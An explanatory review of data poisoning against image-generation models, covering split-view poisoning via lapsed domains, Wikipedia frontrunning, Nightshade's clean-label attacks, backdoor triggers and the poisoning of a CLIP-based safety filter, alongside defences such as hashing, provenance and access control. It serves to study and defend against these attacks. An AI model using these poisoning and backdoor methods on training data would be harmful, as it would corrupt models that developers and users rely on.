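# Data poisoning of image-generation models, and access control as a defence

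## How image generators learn from web data, and who can change that data

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Text-to-image models, which produce an image from a written prompt, are exposed to it because their training data comes from the web. They need hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, too many to commission, so developers gather pictures that belong to strangers. Any of these people can swap a picture, reword its caption or post something new, and some have a motive to poison the data. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for artists who object to scraping, which alters a picture so that a model trained on it starts to get prompts wrong. Vandals or fraudsters could also poison a model by posting altered pictures online.

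The usual defence in computer security is access control, in which a system enforces rules on who may read, add, change or delete data. It suits data in a company's own storage. But much of what shapes an image generator happens before the data gets there, on machines the developer does not run, so the value of access control depends on where an attacker tampers with the data.

### What a model takes from a picture and its caption

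Image generators train on image-text pairs, each containing one image and one caption. Most current generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. During training, a program mixes random noise into an image, and the model uses the noisy image and the caption to predict how to bring the image closer to the clean original. After a very large number of examples, the model can generate an image from pure noise and a prompt.

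Two other components, an image encoder and a text encoder, turn the pictures and captions into numbers. The image encoder compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, because working on every pixel would take too much computation. In *Mage-Flow* (2026), a technical report on a generator with four billion parameters, the image encoder reduces height and width by a factor of 16, so a picture 1,024 pixels square becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 128 numbers in each. Mage-Flow's text encoder is an already trained vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, which is kept frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. The generator in *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) also has a frozen text encoder, and every block of its image model uses the encoded caption through cross-attention, a mechanism that links parts of the picture to the relevant words.

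The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) writes the exercise as a formula:

xₜ = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁

Here x₀ is the latent of the image, x₁ is random noise, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets their proportions in the mixture xₜ. The model receives xₜ, t and the encoded caption, and predicts x₀ − x₁, the direction from the noise to the image. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and this true direction, averaged over the dataset, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

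That loss does not depend on whether the caption is true. If the images with "dog" in their captions show cats, the model with the lowest loss draws cats when someone types "dog".

Dirty-label poison is a training pair whose caption visibly does not match its image, such as a photograph of a cat with the caption "a dog running in snow". Clean-label poison looks correct to a person but still misleads the model. For example, an attacker could take a photograph of a car captioned "a red car" and change its pixels, too faintly for a viewer to notice, so that the image encoder's output resembles its output for a cow. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A model might draw dogs properly for every ordinary prompt but produce the attacker's picture whenever the prompt contains one odd word. An attacker could plant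 a backdoor with either dirty-label or clean-label poison. Backdoor attacks preserve the model's performance on clean inputs (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*), so ordinary quality testing can easily miss them.

The effect of one bad pair depends partly on how many good pairs are in the training data. Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses the most data. Mage-Flow's first stage uses 1.2 billion pairs at low resolution, and later stages use cleaner subsets of 600 million and 300 million. Continued training updates an already trained model on newly collected data, and is common because starting over is expensive. Shan and colleagues estimate that training the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, took about 150,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000. Its makers trained versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 by continuing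 from earlier ones. A hobbyist can fine-tune a downloaded model on 10 to 20 pictures by a single artist, in which case one poisoned picture is 5 to 10 per cent of the data. Companies also use "fine-tuning" for much larger jobs (Mage-Flow's takes 150 million pairs), so the term alone doesn't indicate how much data is involved.

### From a web page to a training run

A dog breeder who posts a photograph on their website controls both the picture file and its alt text, a short description in the page's code that a browser displays if the picture fails to load. Visitors seldom see alt text, so a false description can remain there without bothering anyone, as Shan and colleagues observe. The site's hosting company could also change both the picture and the description. On a photo-sharing platform, anyone with an account can supply their own pictures and descriptions.

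A developer who vets only a few large hosts will leave most of the images unchecked. In *DanQing* (2026), a Chinese dataset of roughly 100 million image-text pairs, the largest domain supplies 3.56 per cent of the images and the thirty-fifth largest supplies 0.17 per cent.

Next, a program called a crawler visits web pages and copies what it finds. Its operator picks the pages, but the breeder decides what is on them. Dataset maintainers then turn the crawled material into one of two products, which *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes. A dataset index is a published list of image addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the images. Maintainers publish an index instead of the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, the best-known index, has five billion entries, and the data they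 point to would fill several hundred terabytes. A snapshot is a copy of web content made at one time and distributed as files. Wikipedia distributes its articles this way.

The choice between an index and a snapshot determines who can still change the data. An index fixes the caption and the address, but the breeder can still replace the image at that address. If the dataset is a snapshot, the breeder's later edits, including honest corrections, don't affect that copy.

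A developer who works from an index of image links may download an image months or years after the index's maintainer saw it. By then the domain's owner may have stopped paying for it and a stranger may have bought it, and the developer then receives whatever the stranger serves. Carlini and colleagues named attacks that exploit this gap split-view poisoning. Many users also rely on a third party's downloading tool, so its programmers have some control over the files too.

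Once the copy is in the developer's storage, the breeder no longer controls it. Engineers, contractors and automated programs do, and they can write to more than the picture files. In the Qwen-Image pipeline, one set of machines filters and encodes the pairs, then places the results in a shared store from which the training machines fetch them. Staff can update this pipeline while training continues. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) publishes latents, the encoded form of the pictures, alongside its open dataset so that other people can skip the encoding. A reviewer who opens a picture is then checking a different file from the one the model learns from. Somebody with write access to the latents could change what the model learns without changing the picture.

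Developers often replace the original web captions at about this point. Aubin and colleagues recaption their images with four different vision-language models, and Mage-Flow's developers do the same with one. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), a corpus of about 100 million images, uses machine captions because alt text is often missing, noisy or only loosely related to the picture. The text then depends on the captioning model and whoever supplied it. Recaptioning prevents the simplest dirty-label attack, since a competent captioning model will write "cat" for a picture of a cat, whatever the original caption said. But some original captions remain in use. Qwen-Image's developers keep a portion of them because they name plants and cartoon characters that a captioning model may fail to recognise, and use two image-text matching models to remove mismatches from that portion.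 *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists such mismatches among the ordinary faults of raw web data, so a mismatch is weak evidence of malice. Recaptioning is less effective against clean-label poison, because the original caption already matches what a person sees in the image.

Filters, some of which run before captioning, discard most of the collected data. MONET began with 2.9 billion pairs and kept 103.8 million, about one in 28. Mage-Flow went from roughly 10 billion to 1.3 billion. The filters check resolution, visual appeal, nudity, watermarks and near-duplicates, and the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes similar sequences for several other recent models. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) adds a model that compares each caption with its image and removes captions that mention things the image does not show. One of MONET's filters drops images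 from a blocklist of domains that includes stock-photo sites, while the others check the image itself. A sharp, attractive photograph with an accurate caption and a malicious change to its pixels has no obvious reason to fail those checks. Its chance of being kept is probably higher than one in 28, because that figure is for average web images, which nobody designed to pass.

Before training starts, the developer's staff also decide how often each kind of image will appear in the training data. Mage-Flow's sampling reduces the share of common objects and scenes, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes using evaluations during training to help select data. Both practices help with unusual subjects, but they probably also make it more likely that a stranger's picture of an unusual subject is included and repeated. After the data is selected, the remaining power over the model lies with whoever controls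 the training code and the finished weights.

Developers still work this way in 2026, though the mix of sources has widened. LAION and COYO, two indexes that draw on a public web crawl, account for about 62 per cent of MONET. *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) starts from more than 10 billion raw web pairs. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) combines web crawls with professional photography platforms and internal collections. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) uses 326 million pairs from public datasets, including GPIC, and 48 million images produced by another generator, Z-Image. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) for its FLUX models lists private purchases from third parties, paid contractors, usage data and synthetic data, but doesn't give the share of each.

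Developers who buy or generate training images still depend on outsiders, but on different ones. Bought images depend on whoever provided them to the supplier, and generated images depend on whoever provided the images used to train the generator, such as Z-Image. GPIC's makers host the image files themselves, which removes the risk of later downloading images from a lapsed domain. However, the images come from Flickr and Wikimedia, where members of the public upload them.

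### Four kinds of attacker

A claim that "an attacker can poison the model" means little until it specifies what the attacker can write to.

| Attacker | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Images and text on pages they own or may edit | Which pages a developer collects, or the copies afterwards |
| Address holder | The image that an indexed address serves | The caption in the index, or the list of addresses |
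| Storage writer | Stored images, captions or latents, as far as their permissions reach | The training code, without separate access to it |
| Model supplier | The training process, or the weights that others download | What later users add in their own training |

Shan and colleagues study a web publisher who can contribute a small number of image-text pairs, with any image and any text, but has no access to the rest of the developer's system. A web publisher can also edit a public wiki page shortly before a snapshot is taken, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning.

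Carlini and colleagues assume that the address holder is fairly unskilled, has little money, and can replace pictures but not the captions, which someone else wrote. This limit matters little if the developer trains on the index's own captions. When the attacker replaces a picture of a dog with one of a cat, the old caption still describes a dog, so the pair becomes dirty-label poison. If the developer captions the images again after downloading them, this method fails and the attacker has to rely on the picture alone.

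An employee, a thief with an employee's password, or a faulty program with broader permissions than its task needs may be able to change the developer's stored data. Unlike a web publisher, who has to guess what the developer collected, each of them can read the collected data and change it after the filters have run.

Model suppliers can poison a model without touching a web page. Shan and colleagues point out that earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models assumed an attacker who could modify the denoising steps or the training loss. Those results show what a malicious supplier could do, but they are poor evidence about someone who can only post pictures. Suppliers also include the people who train the many components that developers borrow. Mage-Flow, for example, takes both its text encoder and its captioning model from the Qwen3-VL family, and any developer who does the same depends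 on the people who trained those models.

### What access control can answer

A developer might want to know whether a training image was harmful when someone first collected it, whether it has changed since, and who had permission to change it. Answering each of these questions requires a different tool.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of a file changes, can reveal whether an image has been altered. If the maintainer of an index publishes a hash beside each address, a user can compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare the two. This test also rejects images that a website has merely resized. A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when an image is resized or re-encoded, but that tolerance may also let a small malicious change through. Developers already use both kinds of hash to find duplicates. Symbiotic-MoE's developers drop repeated files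 by their MD5 hashes, Chandrasegaran and colleagues used SHA-256 to confirm that no two files in GPIC were identical, and Aubin and colleagues used perceptual hashes to catch copies that differ only in compression or scale. Neither kind of hash can show whether the original image was harmless, so an image that was already poisoned when it was collected will still match its recorded hash.

Access control can do a great deal against storage writers by limiting what each person or program may change. It can stop a captioning program from overwriting pictures, or a contractor from changing data that has already passed the filters. It can do almost nothing against web publishers, who have every right to edit their own sites, or against buyers of lapsed domains, whom the domain system recognises as the rightful owners. A developer's permissions also cannot undo what a supplier did to a model before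 releasing it.

A related tool is provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and who changed it. GPIC keeps the retrieval time, licence and attribution for every image, though its published version leaves out the image addresses. Such a record does not prevent poisoning by itself, but a developer who finds one poisoned image can use it to look for others from the same contributor, provided the attacker could not edit the record too. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Black Forest Labs (2026) dated its summary for FLUX 3 to 1 August. These summaries are less detailed than the file-by-file records needed to trace a single poisoned image.

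To tell whether an image was harmful from the start, a developer has to inspect the data or test the trained model. Access control can help only indirectly, if the developer decides in advance whose pictures to accept, and that leaves less data to train on. Mage-Flow's developers began with 10 billion pairs, while Chandrasegaran and colleagues, who used only openly licensed images from two sources, began with 110.6 million. Even they selected images by licence and did not know the people behind the accounts.

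## Measuring how easily outsiders can alter web image datasets

Access control can't stop someone who buys a lapsed domain from changing the images it serves. The risk depends on how many training images are hosted on lapsed domains, what the domains cost, and whether anyone still downloads from them. Carlini and colleagues measured all three in 2022 and 2023. They tested whether an attacker could change training data in practice, which hundreds of earlier papers had assumed when they studied the damage this could do.

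There is good evidence that almost anyone could alter web image datasets, though only a small share of the images in them. It is much less clear what the altered images would do to an image generator, because the research did not include training one.

### How a lapsed domain changes a dataset

In split-view poisoning, the maintainer and the developer see different images for the same index entry. Suppose a kennel club's photograph of a spaniel enters an index in 2021, and the club lets its domain lapse in 2023. An attacker registers the domain and serves a picture of a cat at the old address. A developer who downloads the indexed images in 2024 saves the cat with the caption about a spaniel.

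The attacker doesn't need to know who will download the dataset, or when, because every download gets the new picture for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. Copies made before the purchase are safe. The index is public, so the attacker can also search it for domains whose captions suit the purpose.

Carlini and colleagues counted only expired domains. An attacker could also break into a working website, pressure its owner or tamper with unencrypted traffic, so their figures leave out part of the exposure.

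The attack works only if the developer doesn't check that the downloaded picture is the one the maintainer saw. The programme committee of the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that an attack that works only where ordinary integrity protection is missing reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection, and that three more datasets had appeared without it after they first circulated their results. The committee has a point about novelty, but the reply matters more to anyone who trains on these datasets. The reply is now slightly out of date, since the maintainers of several of the datasets have begun publishing hashes of their images.

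### How many images were for sale

In May 2022 and again in August, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres far from each other to look up every domain name in ten datasets. They called a domain expired only if all four lookups returned a "does not exist" response, to avoid counting a brief outage. They called an expired domain buyable if at least one registrar (a company that sells domain names) was offering it in August. They left out names that squatters hold for resale, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

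They then worked out how much of each dataset a fixed budget would buy. If a domain hosts n images and costs p dollars, its value to the attacker is n/p, the number of images per dollar. The attacker ranks the domains by this figure and buys from the top until the money runs out. With k purchases in a dataset of N images:

share controlled = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / N, where p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ budget

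The table gives results for two large general indexes, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, and for CC3M (Conceptual Captions), which is much smaller and older.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
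| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |

The best-known result is that buying domains hosting 0.01 per cent of the images in any of the datasets would have cost at most $60 a year, at Google Domains' July 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, that is about 40,800 images, or roughly 680 per dollar. The same percentage of CC3M is only 330 images.

The number of images an attacker can control per dollar falls quickly as the budget grows, because the cheapest domains with many images are bought first. A budget of $1,000 buys control of about 204,000 LAION-400M images, or 204 per dollar. That is about 7 per cent of the roughly 2.9 million images in the dataset that were on expired domains. An attacker could control a small share of these for very little money, but controlling all of them would require buying many domains that host few images each.

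The paper's text and table give slightly different figures for the share of images an attacker could buy cheaply. The text gives a range of 0.02 to 0.79 per cent for a modest budget, while the table gives 0.01 to 0.61 per cent for $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues also found that older datasets are easier to poison, since more of their domains have had time to lapse. At the extremes, PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, had 6.48 per cent of its images on expired domains, and LAION-2B-en, from 2022, had 0.29 per cent. But COYO-700M is four years younger than CC3M and had a larger expired share, so age can't be the whole explanation. Maintainers collect from different kinds of website, and some kinds probably disappear faster than others.

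Even a newly released dataset can be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues tested COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it came out, and found that an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1 per cent of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and the domains of some of the first websites they visited had expired before they finished.

### Newer datasets and more recent measurements

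There appears to be no later survey of domain prices for image datasets, but people who download these datasets sometimes report their failed downloads, which give a rough idea of how much has lapsed.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. They needed the images to write new captions for them. Their largest source was DataComp, an index that Carlini and colleagues did not examine. By 3 April 2026 they had tried 371.8 million of its addresses and fetched images from 76.1 per cent of them. Another 2.9 per cent (10.9 million) failed because the domain name system did not recognise the name.

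That is about four times the expired share of LAION-400M in 2022, but the two numbers measure different things. Oh and colleagues were trying to download images, so they had no reason to check whether a domain that failed was for sale, and it might have worked again a week later. The figure could also understate the risk, because a domain that a stranger has already bought works normally and isn't counted as a failure.

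Most dead links are of no use to someone buying lapsed domains. In the same crawl, servers refused 6.5 per cent of requests and reported the file missing for another 6.4 per cent. A working server answered in both cases, so somebody still holds the domain. A general figure for link rot, the gradual failure of web addresses, therefore overstates what an attacker can buy. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024), for instance, reports downloading less than 90 per cent of the required DataComp images. Compared with the 76.1 per cent downloaded in 2026, this suggests that more of the index's links are failing over time, though the two teams used different portions of it.

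Developers usually work around dead links by testing whether each address responds, but an attacker's server would pass this test because it doesn't detect that a domain has a new owner. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used this test when sampling a cleaned re-release of a LAION index, much of which had become unavailable.

Content also changes at URLs that still work. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic text, rechecked a sample of its sources on 3 August 2026 and could reproduce the stored text exactly for only 8 per cent of the PDF records and 5 per cent of the web pages. Text extraction also introduces differences, so these percentages should not be applied to images.

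It is hard to tell from outside whether any of this affects current image generators. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that Stability AI's researchers trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION. By 2024, the company's description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentioned only synthetic data and filtered public data. A domain that changed hands in 2025 can't affect files that a developer downloaded from LAION in 2022 and kept, but a developer who downloads the dataset today is exposed to several more years of expired domains.

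Some dataset makers have stopped relying on other people's servers. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) names poisoning as one of the risks of LAION's decaying links and describes an alternative, CommonCatalog, built from openly licensed images that its makers can store and distribute. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) presents a dataset whose maintainers keep their own copies of the images, which they understand to be in the public domain, partly because others can change what an open-web link serves. Once the maintainer of such a dataset has copied an image, buying the expired domain that hosted it does not change the copy.

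### Who was still downloading the images

An attacker gains nothing from buying a cheap domain if everyone already has a copy of the dataset. To find out whether people were still downloading the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the ten datasets. Three were the buyable domains with the most images, and three were chosen at random. Starting in August 2022, they logged every request that arrived and answered each image request with a "not found" message, so nobody received an altered picture.

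About 15 million requests arrived each month, some of them from web crawlers and other visitors who were not downloading a dataset. To exclude these, Carlini and colleagues counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on the six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of the address's requests to their domains also had to be for images in that dataset. Of the 2,401 internet addresses that requested CC3M images, 70 met the first condition, 2,007 met the second, and 64 met both.

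An attacker holding those domains could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Carlini and colleagues attribute this total to six months of tracking but also report running the server for twelve, so the monthly rate is uncertain. They probably did not mistake ordinary browsing for downloads, because many visitors requested the images in the same random order as the index, which they would have little reason to do unless they were downloading the dataset. These downloads took from hours to weeks.

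If anything, the count is too low. It leaves out teams that spread a download across several internet addresses and anyone who downloads only part of a dataset, because neither meets the first condition. People rarely download the billion-image indexes whole, and one of the subsets that Carlini and colleagues name is LAION-Aesthetics, which was used to train early Stable Diffusion. Their method was therefore probably least able to count the downloads most relevant to image generators.

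The logs also don't record what anyone did with the files. Some of those 800 downloads may have been used to train a commercial model, and others for a student project that was never finished. Internet addresses aren't enough to tell these uses apart, and because the server returned no pictures, there were none to trace into a trained model afterwards.

About 77 per cent of the traffic carried the signature of one program, img2dataset, so most people who download these datasets depend on whatever checks it performs. Oh and colleagues were still using it in 2026.

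### The search for past attacks

Anyone could have carried out a split-view attack for years before the study, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had. They searched for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and whose images had changed too. Either change alone is common and usually harmless, since websites resize images and companies sell domains.

The researchers had the original files for CC3M, so they could compare the images directly. Among domains with more than ten images, one matched the pattern. It belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison, which detected any change to a file, found two more, but their owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily and re-encoded the images.

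LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original files. Only their CLIP embeddings survived, which are lists of numbers that summarise what each picture shows. Carlini and colleagues compared these with embeddings from their own downloads and treated any similarity below 0.99 as a change. By this measure, 183 million images had changed by August 2022, about 45 per cent of the dataset, and 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

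The result for CC3M is fairly convincing up to the time of the search, but the result for LAION-400M is weaker. The few thousand domains checked are roughly one in a thousand of those with a changed image, and they had the most changes, which is where a careless attacker would show up. Someone who replaced a few hundred pictures on a single small site would probably have escaped notice. So might someone who altered pixels too slightly to change the embedding much.

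Criminals already buy expired domains for other purposes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers re-registered the domain of a web analytics service that had closed in 2014. Online shops were still loading code from the domain, which let the attackers steal card details from customers of more than 40 shops. Card theft pays quickly, but it is less obvious how anyone would profit from making an image generator draw cats as dogs.

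The squatter's advertisements show that an index can go wrong without an attacker. Each advertisement was paired with a caption written for another picture, so the pair is indistinguishable from crude dirty-label poison. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes similar mismatches in CC3M, where the captions and addresses are unchanged but the images no longer fit. It also describes a picture of a birthday cake that seems to work as a backdoor trigger, although nobody is known to have planted it. The researchers recovered the trigger pattern from their own model and from a publicly released one. The cake may have been in the data from the beginning, so it isn't evidence of a changed address, but it does suggest that faulty pairs can pass unnoticed from a public index into a released model.

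### From changed images to a changed model

Carlini and colleagues did follow their attack through to a trained model, but the model was OpenCLIP, which doesn't generate images. It is an open version of CLIP, a kind of model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. An image encoder f turns the picture I into a list of numbers, a text encoder g does the same for the text t, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, cos(f(I), g(t)). To use it as a classifier, one compares the picture with a set of class names and takes the name with the highest score:

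predicted class = the k that maximises cos(f(I), g(tₖ))

Training pulls each picture towards its caption, so if 1,000 captions that mention apples come with the same unrelated picture, training pulls that picture towards "apple".

The researchers chose ten class names that appeared often enough in the captions of images on cheap domains that were for sale. For each name, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained it with a single unrelated picture. They made the replacements only in their own copy of LAION-400M, and chose images whose domains would have cost no more than $1,000 to buy. After training, the model gave the substituted picture the attacker's label in 60 per cent of cases.

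In the same training run, the researchers attacked the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filter compares a picture's CLIP embedding with a list of forbidden concepts and flags close matches as not safe for work. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images whose captions LAION had marked as unsafe. The main text reports success above 90 per cent, but the appendix gives 90 per cent, or nine of the ten pictures.

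Each set of 1,000 images is only 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. However, all twenty attacks went into one model, because training a separate one for each would have cost too much, so that model was trained on up to 20,000 replaced images, or about 0.005 per cent. Ten targets are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, even if one treats the targets as independent. The experiment does show that an attacker who controls only the pictures, and has to accept whatever captions the index supplies, can change a model trained on 400 million pairs.

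Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on a classifier, so their results do not give a success rate for image generators. The attack had to make the classifier match one familiar picture to the wrong word, whereas an attack on a generator would have to change what it draws for every prompt containing the word. The attack also used 1,000 copies of the same picture, and a developer who removes duplicates would delete nearly all of them. An attacker could supply varied pictures instead, but Carlini and colleagues did not test that.

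Shan and colleagues trained image generators on poisoned data and measured the effects, but they put the poisoned data directly into the training set. Another team measured how an outsider can get pictures into a dataset. There appears to be no published experiment that combines the two by poisoning a dataset through a split-view attack and then training an image generator on it.

The missing steps could make a large difference. Before training, a developer may write new captions, which would undo the simple swap of a cat for a dog, and will certainly filter the images. If a filter as strict as MONET's kept one image in 28, about 1,460 of the attacker's 40,800 LAION images would remain. Their share of the dataset would stay at 0.01 per cent if the filter removed honest images at the same rate. Images designed to pass the filter would survive more often than that, and crude ones less often.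 Separate experiments have tested how many poisoned images it takes to make a generator go wrong.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

This attack does not work on datasets distributed as snapshots, because their users never return to the original address. But Carlini and colleagues found a comparable weakness in Wikipedia snapshots. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to appear in the snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes the edit just before the article is copied, so the snapshot keeps the edit even after volunteers repair the live page.

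At the time of the study, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a regular order over almost a day. The time an article was copied in one snapshot was therefore a good predictor of when it would be copied in the next. The researchers could estimate the time an article had been copied to within 27 minutes on average, and in most cases could predict its time in the next snapshot to within about 30 minutes.

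The attacker can fail by editing too early, so that a volunteer restores the page before the copy, or by editing too late, after the copy. Let t̂ᵢ be the predicted copying time for article i, and let a be an adjustment, the same for all articles, that shifts the edit earlier or later. The true copying time is unknown but lies between a lower bound tᵢˡᵒʷ and an upper bound tᵢʰⁱᵍʰ. The share of edits that reach the snapshot is then at least

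A(a) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ (1 − p_rev(t̂ᵢ + a; tᵢʰⁱᵍʰ)) · (1 − 𝟙[t̂ᵢ + a > tᵢˡᵒʷ])

where D is the set of articles. The term p_rev is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the upper bound, so the first factor is the chance that it survives long enough. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the edit comes after the lower bound and 0 otherwise, so the second factor drops every edit that might have missed the copy.

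If Wikipedia copied an article some time between 14:00 and 14:30, an edit at 14:05 counts as a failure, even though it may have been in time. An edit at 13:30 has to survive for an hour. About 32 per cent of the reversions in the study took longer than that, so the edit contributes 0.32 to the sum. The average over all articles, with the best value of a, is 0.065. This means an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles, on assumptions unfavourable to the attacker at both ends of the interval.

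Carlini and colleagues repeated the estimate for Wikipedias in 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia, because they thought it wrong to experiment on its volunteers. They estimated how quickly bad edits are undone from 18 months of past edits whose comments marked them as reversals. This leaves out false statements that nobody noticed, so a subtle edit might last longer than they estimated. However, a real attempt to change 6.5 per cent of an encyclopaedia in one day would run into editing limits and account bans, and they acknowledge that poisoning on this scale is unlikely ever to happen. The 6.5 per cent is best taken as the chance that a single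 well-timed edit gets through.

The Wikipedia study applies to pictures only indirectly, because it timed the copying and repair of article text. That text includes each picture's caption and file name, so a well-timed edit could attach a false caption or point to a different picture. The picture itself is a separate file, and the study did not measure how often people replace such files or how quickly others restore them. Some of the image indexes include many pictures from Wikipedia articles, but their makers found those pictures by crawling the web, and a crawler need not follow Wikipedia's snapshot schedule.

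Content that gets into a snapshot may still be lost before a model is trained on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated these later steps for language models, using comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of the pages they scanned. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering. Together, these figures give a randomly chosen page about a 0.13 per cent chance of carrying the attacker's text into the training data. That is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the corpus they used for comparison.

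The same calculation for images would need different terms, for the download, the new caption and the visual filters, and nobody seems to have published one. The text results can't be assumed to apply to images. Graf and colleagues ruled out online advertisements as a route into language models because advertisement content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract. Image crawlers extract different content from a page, and the squatter's advertisements did end up in CC3M.

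## Experiments that make ordinary prompts produce the wrong image

Shan and colleagues started with the poison already in the training data, the point where the dataset measurements stop. Their attacks target ordinary prompts, so someone who types "a dog in the park" gets a picture of something else without typing a trigger.

The attacks worked on every generator the researchers tried. But most of the experiments used small training sets, in which a few hundred poisoned image-caption pairs are a noticeable share. Nearly all the results also come from one group at the University of Chicago.

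### Dirty-label poison in four models

In the simplest attack, the attacker picks a target concept to damage and a destination concept for the model to draw instead. If the target is "dog" and the destination is "cat", the attacker gathers captions that mention dogs and pairs each with a picture of a cat. Shan and colleagues ran this attack on 121 concepts, 91 of them objects and 30 of them art styles.

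The researchers used four models. They trained the first, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd, had already learned from a very large number of pairs. The researchers continued training these three on 100,000 clean pairs with poisoned pairs mixed in.

In the model trained from scratch, 500 poisoned pairs made 77 per cent of the images for the target concept come out wrong, according to an automatic classifier, and 1,000 pairs made 92 per cent come out wrong. The three pretrained models needed slightly more poisoned pairs. About 85 per cent of their images were wrong with 750 pairs, and more than 90 per cent with 1,000.

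Five hundred poisoned pairs are only 0.05 per cent of a million, but they compete mainly with the clean pairs for the same concept, and there are few of those. The results for the pretrained models are more surprising, because each model had seen many correct pictures of dogs before being poisoned. However, continued training does not reuse those pictures, so only the dogs among the 100,000 new clean pairs counteract the poison. The 750 poisoned pairs were about 0.7 per cent of that update, roughly 15 times the share of the 500 pairs in the from-scratch run.

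### How the researchers judged success

The classifier was CLIP. The researchers generated images for a target concept C, had CLIP choose the concept name that best fitted each image, and counted the images for which it chose something other than C:

attack success rate = 1 − (images for C that CLIP labels as C) / (all images generated for C)

Classifiers make mistakes, so Shan and colleagues also recruited 185 people online to rate, on a five-point scale, how accurately generated images matched their prompts. The two lowest ratings counted as a success for the attacker. By this measure, attacks on the model trained from scratch succeeded 82 per cent of the time with 500 poisoned pairs and 98 per cent with 1,000. These rates are a little higher than those measured with CLIP, so classifier errors probably did little to inflate the main results.

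Neither measure shows what the model drew instead. In an attack meant to turn dogs into cats, a bus or a smear also counts as a success, so a success rate of 85 per cent for "dog" doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the images showed cats. This doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to spoil the prompt, but if the attacker wants a particular replacement, such as a rival's product in place of a brand, the figure is an upper limit on how often the attack works.

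### How Nightshade hides the mismatch

Reviewers and captioning models can both catch dirty-label poison, so Nightshade uses clean-label poison instead. For example, a poisoned picture shows a dog and has a caption about a dog, but training on such pictures makes the generator draw cats when asked for dogs. Nightshade also needs fewer pictures than the dirty-label attack, because Shan and colleagues designed each one to have as much effect as possible.

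Part of the effect comes from the captions. A training step on an image captioned "an old man reading in a kitchen while a dog sleeps" spreads its effect across the man, the kitchen and the dog, while a caption like "a photo of a dog" concentrates it on one word. The researchers therefore used the text encoder to rank real captions by similarity to the target concept, and drew the poison samples from the closest matches.

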